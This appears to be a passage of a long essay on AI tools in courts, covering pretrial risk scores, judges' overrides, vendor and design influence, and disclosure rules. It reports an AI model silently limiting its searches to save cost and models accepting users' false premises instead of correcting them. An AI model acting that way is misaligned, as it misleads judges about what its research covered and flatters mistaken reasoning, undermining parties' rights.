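They suggest two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the score didn't sort people well in Dane County, since defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Similar tools aren't much better elsewhere. A review of six pretrial tools, cited in *Man and machine*, found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that a person who goes on to misbehave has a higher score than one who doesn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5.

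The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if, for example, they had to put up a small sum. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented misconduct by only a few defendants. The unchanged crime figures would also be weak evidence about whether commissioners used the score wisely, because wise and foolish use would have led to nearly the same amount of crime.

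### Whether commissioners should have followed the score more

The trial had no group of cases decided by the score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate the best and worst results such a group might have had. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas commissioners demanded it in about 25%. Following every recommendation would have led to significantly more needless cash bail.

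Whether that makes the score worse depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a missed risk. For violent crime, the evidence favoured the commissioners if one case of needless bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as one missed crime. For missed court dates, it had to count at least 1.63 times as much. Below those values the data didn't clearly favour either side, and they didn't favour the score at any value.

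The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and it also recommended much more needless bail than the commissioners imposed. Llama 3 is now old, and the researchers tried only one set of instructions, so this is weak evidence about what a current model would do.

In this county, then, commissioners were probably right to override the score as often as they did. However, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only about 40% of the trial's cases and call their results an illustration of their method. Kleinberg and his co-authors viewed algorithms more favourably in their New York study, but they simulated a more sophisticated algorithm that no judge used.

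The researchers looked for cases in which showing judges the score would help. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show it only when the ratings were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even this rule would have prevented only about one mistake per 100 cases.

### What an average can hide

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects on different groups. In Imai and colleagues' data, 79% of women got a signature bond when the judge didn't see the score and 84% did when the judge saw it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. If these shifts are real, the score widened an existing gap between men and women, even though its formula doesn't include sex. But the data include only 400 women, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. They found no clear difference by race.

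The trial may also have understated the score's influence, because the same commissioners handled cases with and without it. After a few months of reading the printouts, a commissioner might learn that old missed court dates raise the score and start giving them more weight in every case. Decisions would then change in both groups of cases, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal this effect.

Imai and colleagues tested for something similar by checking whether a day with many scored cases affected decisions on the next hearing day, and found no sign that it did. But the test could reliably detect only an effect large enough to multiply the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. It was also unsuited to detecting slow learning, which would affect all hearing days alike.

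### Who overrides, and for whom

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. According to *Man and machine*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges there often overrode its recommendations and that its influence shrank over time.

Stevenson and Doleac also looked at which defendants judges sentenced differently from the recommendation. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the score advised, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Their tentative simulation suggests that always following the score would have led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. Since the legislature mainly wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, the judges' overrides worked against the tool's purpose.

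Some of these overrides may reflect a difference in values rather than a mistake. A judge may think a 19-year-old burglar deserves a shorter sentence even if his age makes him more likely to offend again, but she has no such reason to treat defendants differently by race. The judges may have known things about the cases that the data don't include, but bias would also produce this pattern.

Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions similarly found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Like the Virginia study, it relies on court records rather than an experiment, so unrecorded differences between defendants could explain part of the gap.

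These studies complicate the case for letting judges override risk scores. Overrides can protect defendants from bad scores, but if judges use them more generously for white defendants, they can bring back the unequal treatment that the scores were supposed to reduce.

*Man and machine* summarises a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), which found that a minority made better bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. To find out why, the researchers went through the case reports and collected details the algorithm didn't use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances.

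The better judges were less likely to release people who had aggravating circumstances or faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of whether someone would misbehave. These patterns come from only 62 judges, but they suggest that overriding the score well depends on knowing which extra facts matter. Courts could act on this by telling a judge whether the people she released against the score's advice later misbehaved.

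### The rest of the evidence

Older studies suggest larger effects than the Dane County trial, but they are less reliable. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies of risk assessment tools, again according to *Man and machine*. They found that the odds of incarceration with a tool in use were 0.63 times the odds without one. If half of all defendants would otherwise have been locked up, the share would fall to about 39%. The odds of reoffending were 0.85 times the odds without a tool, so the tools seemed to reduce both.

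However, more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Many studies compare a court before and after it adopted a tool. A county that wants to jail fewer people may adopt a score and, in the same year, tell prosecutors to stop asking for bail in minor cases. Jailing would then fall even if no judge looked at the score.

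Laboratory experiments avoid this problem but rarely involve judges. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people were more accurate with advice than alone, but still less accurate than the algorithm. How advice is presented may also affect decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to decide parole cases. When a display showed them how ethnically biased the AI might be, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than those they made without AI. The participants faced no consequences for a wrong decision, so courts would have to test such a display with judges before relying on it.

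Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in *Man and machine* that AI decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. That is a fair summary of the research on risk scores, and the Dane County trial is the strongest evidence for it.

### Whether this should ease fears of automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also argue that the evidence should ease fears of automation bias. They are partly right about simple risk scores, which judges do not always follow. In Dane County, commissioners who saw the score still went against it in about a quarter of cases, and judges in Virginia became less responsive to their scores.

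However, counting overrides can't rule out automation bias, because the bias depends on how judges respond when the output is wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues checked whether commissioners who saw the score were better at overriding it correctly and found no clear sign that they were. In the final results, commissioners also moved towards a score that Griffin and colleagues think probably sorted defendants poorly, and some defendants had to find $500 as a result. This shift doesn't prove automation bias, since a commissioner who had no way of knowing that the score was weak could reasonably give it some weight.

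The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few tools. Dane County's commissioners could override the score freely, but in a court that asked judges to justify every override, or counted overrides when deciding promotions, following the score would be safer for a judge's career. Workload may also matter. *Man and machine* notes that it affects how people respond to decision aids in other fields, and overworked courts are the ones most interested in using AI.

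The most important limit is that nearly all of this research concerns scores, but judges increasingly use language models that produce written analysis. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded legal research and document drafting from their review, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't cover those uses.

Written analysis probably influences judges differently than risk scores do. A judge who reads the file at a bail hearing can weigh a score against what she has read. When she later rules on a search, an AI summary may be her main source, and she can't correct for an omission she doesn't know about, such as the burglary defendant's refusal at his door.

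An AI tool's influence is also harder to measure in a written ruling than in a choice between two kinds of bail. A judge might reject the outcome in an AI-written draft but keep its account of the facts, which an appeals court may later rely on. Her ruling would count as an override, even though most of it came from the tool.

Courts could still use Dane County's design to measure how AI tools affect outcomes. A court could have a language model summarise every file, give the summary to the judge only in even-numbered cases, and compare how often each side wins with and without the summary. To find out whether the rulings were also better, it would need experienced judges to read the full files and assess the decisions without knowing which ones involved a summary.

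## How developers and vendors can shape rulings

Before a judge opens a case, developers have already decided what her decision aid will show. They choose what a risk score predicts, which judgments a search can find, and what instructions a language model gets with each question. These choices are unavoidable, and they influence what the judge reads even when developers make them in good faith. The judge can allow for the choices she knows about, but few of them appear on her screen.

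### What a risk score predicts

*Man and machine* lists a new arrest, a missed court date and a new conviction among the outcomes that risk tools are designed to predict. A tool would rank the same defendants differently depending on which outcome it predicts. If it predicts new arrests, a man who smokes cannabis on a heavily policed corner may score higher than a man who beats his partner at home, because the police are more likely to see the smoker. A tool that predicts convictions leaves out arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but its scores partly reflect which defendants had good lawyers.

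Developers can also merge several outcomes into one. Suppose a tool predicts "pretrial failure", which covers both a missed hearing and a new robbery. The burglary defendant might be rated "high" mainly because he is likely to miss a hearing, but a judge could easily read that rating as a warning that he is dangerous.

Some choices only make the tool easier to use. According to *Man and machine*, the designers of the Public Safety Assessment, the score used in the Dane County trial, appear to have estimated the weights for its nine factors by logistic regression and then rounded them to whole numbers. With this method, factors that multiply the odds by 1.6 and by 2.4 would both count as 2. Anyone can check such a score by hand, but the rounding makes it somewhat less accurate.

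### Where "high risk" begins

The cut-off for "high risk" is the clearest case of a policy choice made in software. In this invented example, a tool scores 1,000 defendants, and its estimates are right on average:

| Estimated risk of missing court | Defendants | Would miss court | Would come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| 35% | 200 | 70 | 130 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
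| 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 |

With a cut-off of 30%, the tool labels 350 people high risk, of whom 155 would miss court and 195 would come back. If the developer raises the cut-off to 40%, only 150 people get the label. Of the 200 who lose it, including the burglary defendant at 35%, 130 would have come back and 70 would not. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 15%, the tool labels 600 of the 1,000 high risk. The defendants and the formula are the same in all three versions.

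The data can't settle which version is right. As in Dane County, the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $M$ be the harm of failing to label someone who then misses court, and $W$ the harm of labelling someone who would have come back. For a person with risk $p$, labelling does less harm on average when $pM > (1-p)W$. The best cut-off $t$ is therefore

$$t = \frac{W}{M+W}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \frac{M}{W} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

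A cut-off of 30% makes sense if a missed court date is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless label, and a cut-off of 40% if it is 1.5 times as bad. Whoever sets the cut-off chooses that ratio, perhaps without noticing. *Man and machine* likewise calls the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

Officials in Dane County, whom residents can question, set the county's policy on how much risk to accept, whereas a county that keeps a vendor's default setting leaves that choice to the vendor. In either county, moving the cut-off would change what 200 defendants had to argue against, but it wouldn't change all 200 bail decisions, since commissioners in Dane County often went against the score.

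### What JudgeGPT could read

Tools that answer questions in writing require more design choices, in public projects as well as commercial ones. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe in *Courts of Tomorrow* how they built JudgeGPT with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy for a trial with the country's judges. They published far more about the tool's design than companies usually do, so readers can trace how the system handles a question.

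JudgeGPT searches 943 statutes and 128,292 judgments. About 85% of the judgments come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges commonly use when they write rulings. The rest come from the Supreme Court and the high courts of Lahore and Sindh. Pakistan has three other high courts, and their judgments are in the collection only if easylaw.ai supplied them. The judgments date from 1900 to 2024, so the collection doesn't include Justice Shah's 2025 ruling on AI in the courts.

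The software cuts each document into passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When a judge asks a question, the software ranks the passages by how well their words match the question and gives the top ten to the language model. If the judge types "flatmate" and the leading judgment says "co-occupant", passages from that judgment may rank below the top ten, and the model will then answer without them.

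The ten passages total about 10,000 tokens. The model can take in 128,000, including the recent conversation. The researchers could have sent more passages, but longer inputs cost more and can make the model less likely to use the passage that matters. Ten is a defensible number, but it limits what every answer can draw on. JudgeGPT cites the passages in footnotes that a judge can open, but it doesn't show her which passages ranked just below the top ten.

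Newer tools can make this kind of choice themselves while they work. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked the model Claude Fable 5 to study the public comments on a federal agency's decision to withdraw its environmental rules. It had to find objections based on the agency's legal authority or on people's reliance on the old rules, and judge whether the agency had answered them. In 18 minutes, the model found the docket of 88,800 comments, downloaded more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo with precise citations.

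Ho and Martin noticed only by going through the tool's steps that it had taken just the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money. They point out that a search for "law professors" could miss an objection that only the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had raised.

### What the system prompt told the model

Judges using JudgeGPT could not see or edit its system prompt. The prompt described the model as helping a judge "in all of his/her work", with research, summaries, drafting and translation as examples, and included the instruction to "make sure to only cite cases given to you".

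The rule on citations is a sensible defence against invented cases. But it also keeps any case missing from the collection out of the answer, even when the model learned about that case in training. The phrase about "all" of a judge's work is harder to defend, because a judge's work includes deciding who wins. Mehmood and colleagues write that the prompt discourages inappropriate uses, but the wording they publish doesn't instruct the model to refuse when a judge asks for a verdict. It also doesn't instruct the model to give the arguments on both sides or to warn the judge when the search finds nothing useful.

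The researchers addressed some of these risks elsewhere. They told judges with access to the tool to verify its output, and the judges who got targeted training practised doing so. But one more sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to mention contrary rulings, could have changed the answers that 1,377 judges received. Those judges were best placed to suggest such a sentence, but they couldn't read the prompt.

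The project had a public purpose and public partners, but JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. The researchers controlled the prompt and the documents, while OpenAI, a private company in another country, had trained the model that generated answers from them.

### The model's default answers

A language model also has tendencies from its training, which matter most when the law gives no clear answer. American judges often ask what a word in a statute or contract ordinarily means. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has argued that language models could help with this. In a 2024 insurance case, he asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

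A model's answer to a legal question depends on whose writing it was trained on and which answers the developer's staff rewarded. Ho and Martin give the example of ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve", which they trace to training data from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common. That habit is harmless, but if the same workers used "dwelling" more broadly than the people who wrote a burglary statute, a judge who consulted the model might get the answer that the statute covers a garden shed, without anyone at the company having intended it.

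The model may also go along with whatever the question suggests. Ho and Martin cite research that found its judgments about ordinary meaning extremely sensitive to how the user phrases the prompt. In their own test on a case about TikTok, they included an incorrect account of a precedent in a question, and the model accepted the error and reasoned from it. If a judge wrongly assumes that the flatmate's consent made the search lawful and asks why, the model will probably give her a good explanation instead of correcting her.

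Another default affects what judges ask at hearings. When Ho and Martin had a model write questions for a panel of appeals judges, the questions were divided among the issues in about the same proportions as the parties' briefs. Judges often press the parties on what they avoided instead. A judge who relied on the model's list might never ask the burglary prosecutor why his brief has only one line on what happened at the door.

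### Experiments with opinionated assistants

How much these tendencies matter depends on whether judges notice and ignore them, and the best evidence on that comes from experiments with people who aren't judges. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant that suggested text as they typed. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, and the writers could ignore its suggestions. Those with an assistant were more likely to argue its side in their posts and to favour that side in a survey afterwards.

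The survey is important because it showed that participants' stated opinions moved too. Their use of suggested sentences alone would not have shown this, since people might accept a sentence to save time without believing it. The experiment was limited to one topic, on which many people may not have had firm views.

Later studies extended the result. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had about 300 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor who divided money between public services, discussed the division with the chatbot and then revised it. The partisan chatbots moved participants' decisions towards the chatbot's side, even when participants belonged to the opposite party. People who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but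 the link was weak.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) also tested suggestions made while people were writing, with 2,582 participants and contested subjects such as the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice it was biased. The shift was larger than when participants read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

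None of these studies tested judges, and there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect on a ruling. A judge has read opposing briefs, must fit her reasons to precedent and knows that a higher court may check them. The researchers also deliberately gave their assistants a strong bias, whereas a legal research tool would probably have only a slight one. Participants reported their attitudes soon after the task, so the effect may fade.

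Other differences suggest that judges could be easier to influence than study participants. A drafting tool writes whole paragraphs rather than the ends of sentences, and a judge with forty cases has less time to reflect than a paid volunteer with one question. Rodriguez decides before he asks for a draft, which offers some protection, but Fisher's participants also decided first and then changed their decisions. The finding about warnings should worry courts most, because telling judges to beware of bias is one of the easiest safeguards to adopt. It is reasonable to conclude that a slanted draft could sway some judges in close cases, though nobody has shown how large the effect would be.

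### Who sells to the courts

Several companies can be involved in a single draft. Samantha Jessner is testing a tool in Los Angeles made by the start-up Learned Hand. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A court that signs with Learned Hand therefore also depends on those three companies, which may not be party to the contract.

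The Los Angeles County Superior Court has a contract worth roughly $314,000, and six judges and their research attorneys are trying the product. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement that gives access to seven attorneys in civil and probate cases. Learned Hand announced the Los Angeles project as support "across the full arc of a case", but the court told Wu that it was limiting the tool to certain civil motions for now.

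The contract covers more than the pilot. Documents obtained by CalMatters show that it includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. It allows the court to use the tool on motions to suppress evidence, the kind the burglary defendant has filed, and on requests from convicted people to reopen their cases. A spokesperson said the court was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, though the contract also permits tests on live cases.

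Jessner, who chairs the court's technology committee, told CalMatters that until recently she hadn't known the AI tool might be used beyond civil cases. For ethical reasons, judges there don't see contract negotiations. This keeps them out of financial dealings, but it also means they don't know what the contract lets the vendor do, even though they are responsible for the rulings.

Vendors can influence which cases courts use their tools on. In emails that CalMatters obtained, Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, suggested that Riverside start with one common civil motion and expand quickly. He asked officials to list the motions that caused them "the most pain", and the court later suggested death penalty petitions and parole revocations because of their huge files. This is ordinary salesmanship, but it means that cases are chosen by how much work they cause, and an omission may be hardest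 to spot in the cases with the largest files.

Courts can inspect only some of what shapes an AI tool's output. In announcing a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court, Learned Hand (2025) describes its product as a "closed universe" that draws only on verified legal sources and guidance from the court. The product places those sources beside its text so that staff can check each claim. Before signing, people at the court compared the tool's output with the court's own work in past cases, which is a better test than a sales demonstration. But even with restricted sources, the model's training affects how it weighs and words what it finds.

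The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilots. Klapper argues that a machine's advantage over a human judge is that people can test it, though he doesn't claim that the product is free of bias. His argument is fair, but the advantage does little for a defendant until someone outside the company can see the tests.

Wu reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to supply AI tools to the US federal courts, but does not give their terms. These companies' reach may be wider than Learned Hand's, since Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, whose AI research function came first in the survey of federal judges. An older example is Equivant, the company behind the COMPAS risk score. *Man and machine* notes that the company has released only limited documentation, so outside researchers have had to infer from the scores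 that the formula is probably a simple weighted sum. Defendants who ask for the formula may also be told that it is a trade secret.

### Updates and dependence on one supplier

A vendor can change a product after a court has tested it. Suppose the staff in Los Angeles run fifty old suppression motions through the tool in spring and find that its summaries always mention a resident's refusal at the door. In summer, one of the model companies releases a cheaper version, and the vendor switches to it. The new summaries are shorter and leave out the refusal in four of the fifty cases. The screen looks the same, and the court still relies on the spring test.

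Ho and Martin suggest that courts record which model and version produced each result, because an update can make that result impossible to reproduce. Without that record, an appeals court that wondered why a summary omitted the refusal couldn't rerun the summary with the same model and version.

Relying on one supplier makes mistakes harder to catch. Rodriguez's staff check AI-generated text in Westlaw or Lexis, which works well when the text came from a different supplier. If the research, the draft and the citation check all come from the same company, a case missing from its database will be missed at every stage.

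Ho and Martin found large differences between vendors. When asked to identify every federal crime, a Westlaw tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In a comparison of open meeting laws in several states, it gave no answer for Tennessee and analysed a Pennsylvania law on municipal pensions instead of the state's open meeting law. Claude Fable 5 was clearly better on at least seven of ten states, though it also made mistakes.

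These tasks show that a judge with a single supplier may have no way of knowing what another supplier's tool would have found. They don't establish which product is best overall, because there are only a few of them, Ho and Martin chose them, and Ho directs the Stanford lab that built its own research tool.

### When the court is the developer

Courts could avoid vendors by building their own tools, as several courts in Brazil have done. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool of the same name, describes their systems. Rio de Janeiro's state court has ASSIS, which drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings. The labour courts have ChatJT, the Superior Court of Justice has Logos, and the Supreme Court has MARIA, which writes summaries for its opinions.

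Brazil's Resolution 615 of March 2025 governs the judiciary's use of AI nationwide. It sorts tools by risk, requires regular audits of the high-risk ones and makes courts enter every tool in a national register. It forbids using AI to predict reoffending from someone's personality. Judges may have AI summarise or draft, but may not ask it what the outcome should be. This account comes from an article by Ferrari, a federal judge who helped write the resolution, so it is well informed but not independent. The article describes what the resolution requires rather than how well courts obey it.

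Public ownership doesn't make the tools neutral. Ferrari and colleagues report that ChatJT is meant to help judges produce rulings in line with prevailing precedent, and that Logos is meant to make decisions faster and more uniform. Those are legitimate aims for a high court, but a trial judge who thinks a precedent doesn't fit her case now starts from a draft that applies it. The higher court used to have to persuade or reverse her, but such a tool can put the court's view in the first paragraph of the draft before she has formed her own.

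China's courts use software to supervise judges much more openly. In the Same Type Case Reference system, which dates from 2015, a judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software finds similar cases. It can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and write a draft. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the system is partly meant to tighten supervision of ordinary judges and limit their discretion.

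The Supreme People's Court added a national language model, FaXin, in 2024. Ferrari and colleagues write that it alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that the record counts in the judge's performance review. Their source is an unpublished manuscript by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir, so the claim needs confirmation, but it is consistent with reports that judges in some Chinese settings must explain in writing why they disagree with the software. Official descriptions may overstate how much judges use such systems. Studies of Shanghai's System 206, which assists in criminal cases, found that it was used mostly for simple, common ones.

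If the alerts work as described, they undercut the Supreme People's Court's promise that judges may decline an AI tool's help at any time. A judge who thinks a burglar deserves two years, when the software predicts three, can still impose two, but she knows that a supervisor will hear about it and that it may affect her career. If she imposes three, her sentence is added to the data used to predict later ones, and after some years the predictions would partly reflect how obedient judges have been.

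That arrangement gives influence to the court's leadership, not a private vendor. The leadership can affect cases it would otherwise see only on appeal, if at all. Brazil's rules protect individual judges much more, but they also rely on central judicial authorities to restrain themselves. The National Council of Justice, which wrote the resolution and keeps the register, doesn't supervise the Supreme Court, which is one of the courts that build such tools.

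### Deliberate steering

Nearly all the effects described above are unintended, but a firm could also try to change rulings on purpose. It might favour landlords because they are its customers, or give judges a special version of its product while it is being sued. A model company could learn from a judge's questions which way she is leaning. The JudgeGPT researchers could read their users' chats, with the judges' consent and for research. Ho and Martin want contracts to stop an AI firm with a case before a judge from reading that judge's prompts and adjusting its arguments.

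Ho and Martin give no example of an AI vendor steering judges, and neither CalMatters nor Wu reports one. Ho and Martin instead draw a comparison with Uber, which identified regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with cars that never came. That was deliberate deception by a software company, but it did not involve courts.

A closer parallel comes from medicine. In 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion, which made patient-record software, would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company had taken money from an opioid maker to design alerts that would encourage doctors to prescribe opioids. Like judges who use AI tools, the doctors made every decision themselves, and they could ignore the alerts.

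That case shows that a vendor can sell influence over professionals who believe they are in charge. It doesn't show that any court vendor has done so, and built-in influence is much better documented. But the lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because detecting one would require comparing the tool's output for one judge with what it would have produced for another, and neither the judge nor the parties can normally do that.

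### Contracts, audits and open systems

Courts have the most power over a vendor before they sign a contract. Ho and Martin propose that courts run their own platform, on which judges can put the same question to models from several companies and compare the answers. This would also make courts less dependent on one supplier. The contracts should forbid the companies from keeping judges' prompts or training on them, and should require notice of important changes to a model. They should also limit a vendor's ability to treat judges differently from other users, such as by giving them a special version of a model.

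The cost seems manageable. Stanford runs a similar platform for nearly 40,000 students and staff with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. South Korea's Supreme Court, which is developing its own model for sentencing, has spent more than $7 million. It is less certain that vendors would accept the terms. Ho and Martin concede that even a contract for the whole federal judiciary might be smaller than one with a mid-sized company that has many engineers, which is a good reason for courts to buy together.

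A contract can require notice of an update, but courts need repeatable tests to find out whether the new version is worse. A court could keep a few hundred decided cases hidden from the vendor and run the tool on them again after each update. It could also, as in Liu's bias tests, change the defendant's name or which side's brief comes first, and count how often the draft reaches a different result. Free Law Project's *Artificial Intelligence Policies for Development of AI Systems* comes close to this. It requires the American non-profit to re-evaluate its tools at least once a year, or sooner after a major update, and to record failures and version changes in a standard document.

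Audits are most convincing when the auditor is independent of the developer. A vendor's unpublished tests lack this independence. Brazil's system has a similar weakness, because courts must set up internal bodies to oversee tools they may have built themselves. Vendors can also refuse to take part. Ho and Martin report that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters opted out of other efforts to compare legal AI products. A court could make participation a condition of purchase.

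Openness is easy for some channels and difficult for others. A court could publish a tool's system prompt, the list of sources it searches, the number of passages it retrieves and the cut-offs it uses on a single page. Lawyers would then notice that three high courts were missing from the list. Vendors may object that competitors would copy their prompts, but courts don't have to accept that as a reason for hiding instructions about how to present a criminal case. Publishing a prompt also makes it easier for a party to write filings that exploit it, but the burglary defendant's lawyer can only object to a slanted instruction if she can read it.

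The model itself is harder to inspect. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, a court can run the software on its own machines and freeze the version it tested. Such models have tended to lag behind the best commercial ones in quality, though Ho and Martin think the gap appears to be closing. A frozen model also misses later corrections unless the court tests and installs them. And having the files doesn't reveal why the model reads "dwelling" broadly, because they contain billions of numbers with no explanation of what each one does. Repeated tests are a better way to find such leanings.

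There is no correct cut-off for "high risk", even with these remedies, so a county can only decide who chooses it. If its elected board had to vote between 30% and 40%, with the table of 1,000 defendants in front of it, members would have to say in public whether sparing 130 people a needless label is worth failing to flag 70 who won't come to court.

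## How a party can learn that AI was used

A county board that votes on a cut-off shows the public how its risk score works in general, but a party who wants to contest a ruling has to find out what happened in his own case. Suppose the judge admits the stolen goods against the burglary defendant. Her ruling relies on the flatmate's consent and never mentions that he told the officers to leave. His lawyer suspects that an AI summary left this out. To argue the point, she needs three facts:

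1. that the judge or her staff used an AI tool
2. what the tool produced
3. how the tool worked, including its model, its instructions and the documents it could search

The judge usually knows whether AI was used, but not always. FedScoop quotes Judge Julien Neals as saying that his intern used ChatGPT "without disclosure". The AI summary may be in the court's system, on a vendor's servers or in a clerk's personal account, and it may disappear within weeks. The vendor and the company behind the model know how the tool worked, and the court knows what its contract entitles it to know. The defendant gets none of this unless somebody volunteers it or a rule requires it.

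### What judges have to disclose

Colombia has the strictest rule of the six court systems compared here. Under the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), judges and staff must report their use of generative AI. If it affects a substantive decision, they must name the tool, the model, the company and the date, explain what they used it for, and give their prompts. They must also mark any text the tool wrote, for example with quotation marks or italics. The aim is to give the people affected a real chance to dispute the results. Universidad de los Andes, which keeps a database of such instruments, lists the agreement as mandatory.

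The council acted after a Constitutional Court ruling of August 2024, known as T-323. That case concerned a judge who had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's health cover and printed his questions and the chatbot's answers in his decision. The council's rule requires a judge to give her prompts and mark the text she copied, but she doesn't have to file an answer that she read and didn't copy. The burglary defendant's lawyer would learn that the judge had asked for a summary, but might never see the summary. The agreement also doesn't specify what happens to a ruling if the judge fails to disclose.

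In Brazil, the National Council of Justice's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lets judges choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record that AI was used. The Brazilian lawyer Ana Amelia Menna Barreto (2026) concludes in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?* that judges don't have to disclose AI use in the decision.

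The CNJ wants the public to know about AI in the courts, provided this doesn't harm the efficiency or credibility of court decisions. It requires any electronic case system that uses AI to list the models and their versions on its main screen. A Brazilian lawyer can therefore find out which tools a court has, but not whether the judge used one in her client's case.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges in England and Wales that they are "not generally obliged" to describe their research or preparatory work, including any use of AI. If a person without a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask about it and about any checks for accuracy, but the guidance gives that person no right to ask the judge the same questions.

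American federal judges have even less specific advice. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, their interim guidance recommends that they consider whether to disclose AI use, and to whom. CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* reports that the state's interim policy has applied to all judges and court employees since October 2025, on personal as well as court devices. The policy appears to impose no duty to inform the parties.

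California courts that allow generative AI must have a policy on it. The Judicial Council of California (2025) says these policies must require a label on any work for the public that consists entirely of AI output. The label must identify the system and describe how the court used it. Under a separate standard for judicial work, judges "should consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public, as summarised in the Judicial Council's *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

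ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* adds that judges decide which of their tasks fall under the looser standard. The Santa Barbara Superior Court's local policy (2025) likewise covers judges only outside their adjudicative role. A court must therefore label a leaflet about jury parking if AI wrote all of it, but doesn't have to label a ruling that AI drafted.

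Freedom of information law can help a party learn whether AI was used when the decision-maker is a government department. Craggs (2025), in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, describes a man who suspected the UK tax authority, HMRC, of using AI because its rejection letters were so alike. HMRC refused to confirm or deny it until a tribunal ordered it to answer. This approach doesn't work for judges, because the UK's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover courts and neither does the US federal act. Journalists have obtained court contracts with AI vendors, but these show only what the courts bought.

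### A judge who volunteered it

The best-known voluntary disclosure of AI use is in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The taxpayers in eleven appeals, with about £15 million at stake, wanted HMRC to hand over documents about offshore trusts. Judge Christopher McNall decided the request without a hearing and granted part of it. His decision is dated 22 August, although Sargeant's review places it in September.

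McNall ends with a section on his own use of AI. He used Copilot mainly to summarise the documents, satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, and did not use it for legal research. He thought the case suited AI because all the arguments were in writing and he didn't have to decide whether anyone was honest. He notes that he was not obliged to disclose any of this.

The parties therefore learned the first of the three facts, but only part of the second. McNall doesn't include his prompts or the summaries, or explain how he checked the summaries, and the word "principally" allows for other uses. This gap does little harm here because he lists the five submissions he considered and both sides have all of them, so a lawyer can check in an afternoon whether he overlooked an argument. The same check would take weeks in a case with 5,000 pages of transcript.

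McNall also refused to order HMRC to disclose its internal papers, partly because he had to decide whether tax was due, not what officials had privately thought about it. Opponents of compulsory disclosure make much the same argument about judges.

### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

The main argument for a duty to disclose is that a party can't contest what he doesn't know about. Opponents can reply that he can still appeal a wrong ruling, whatever caused the mistake.

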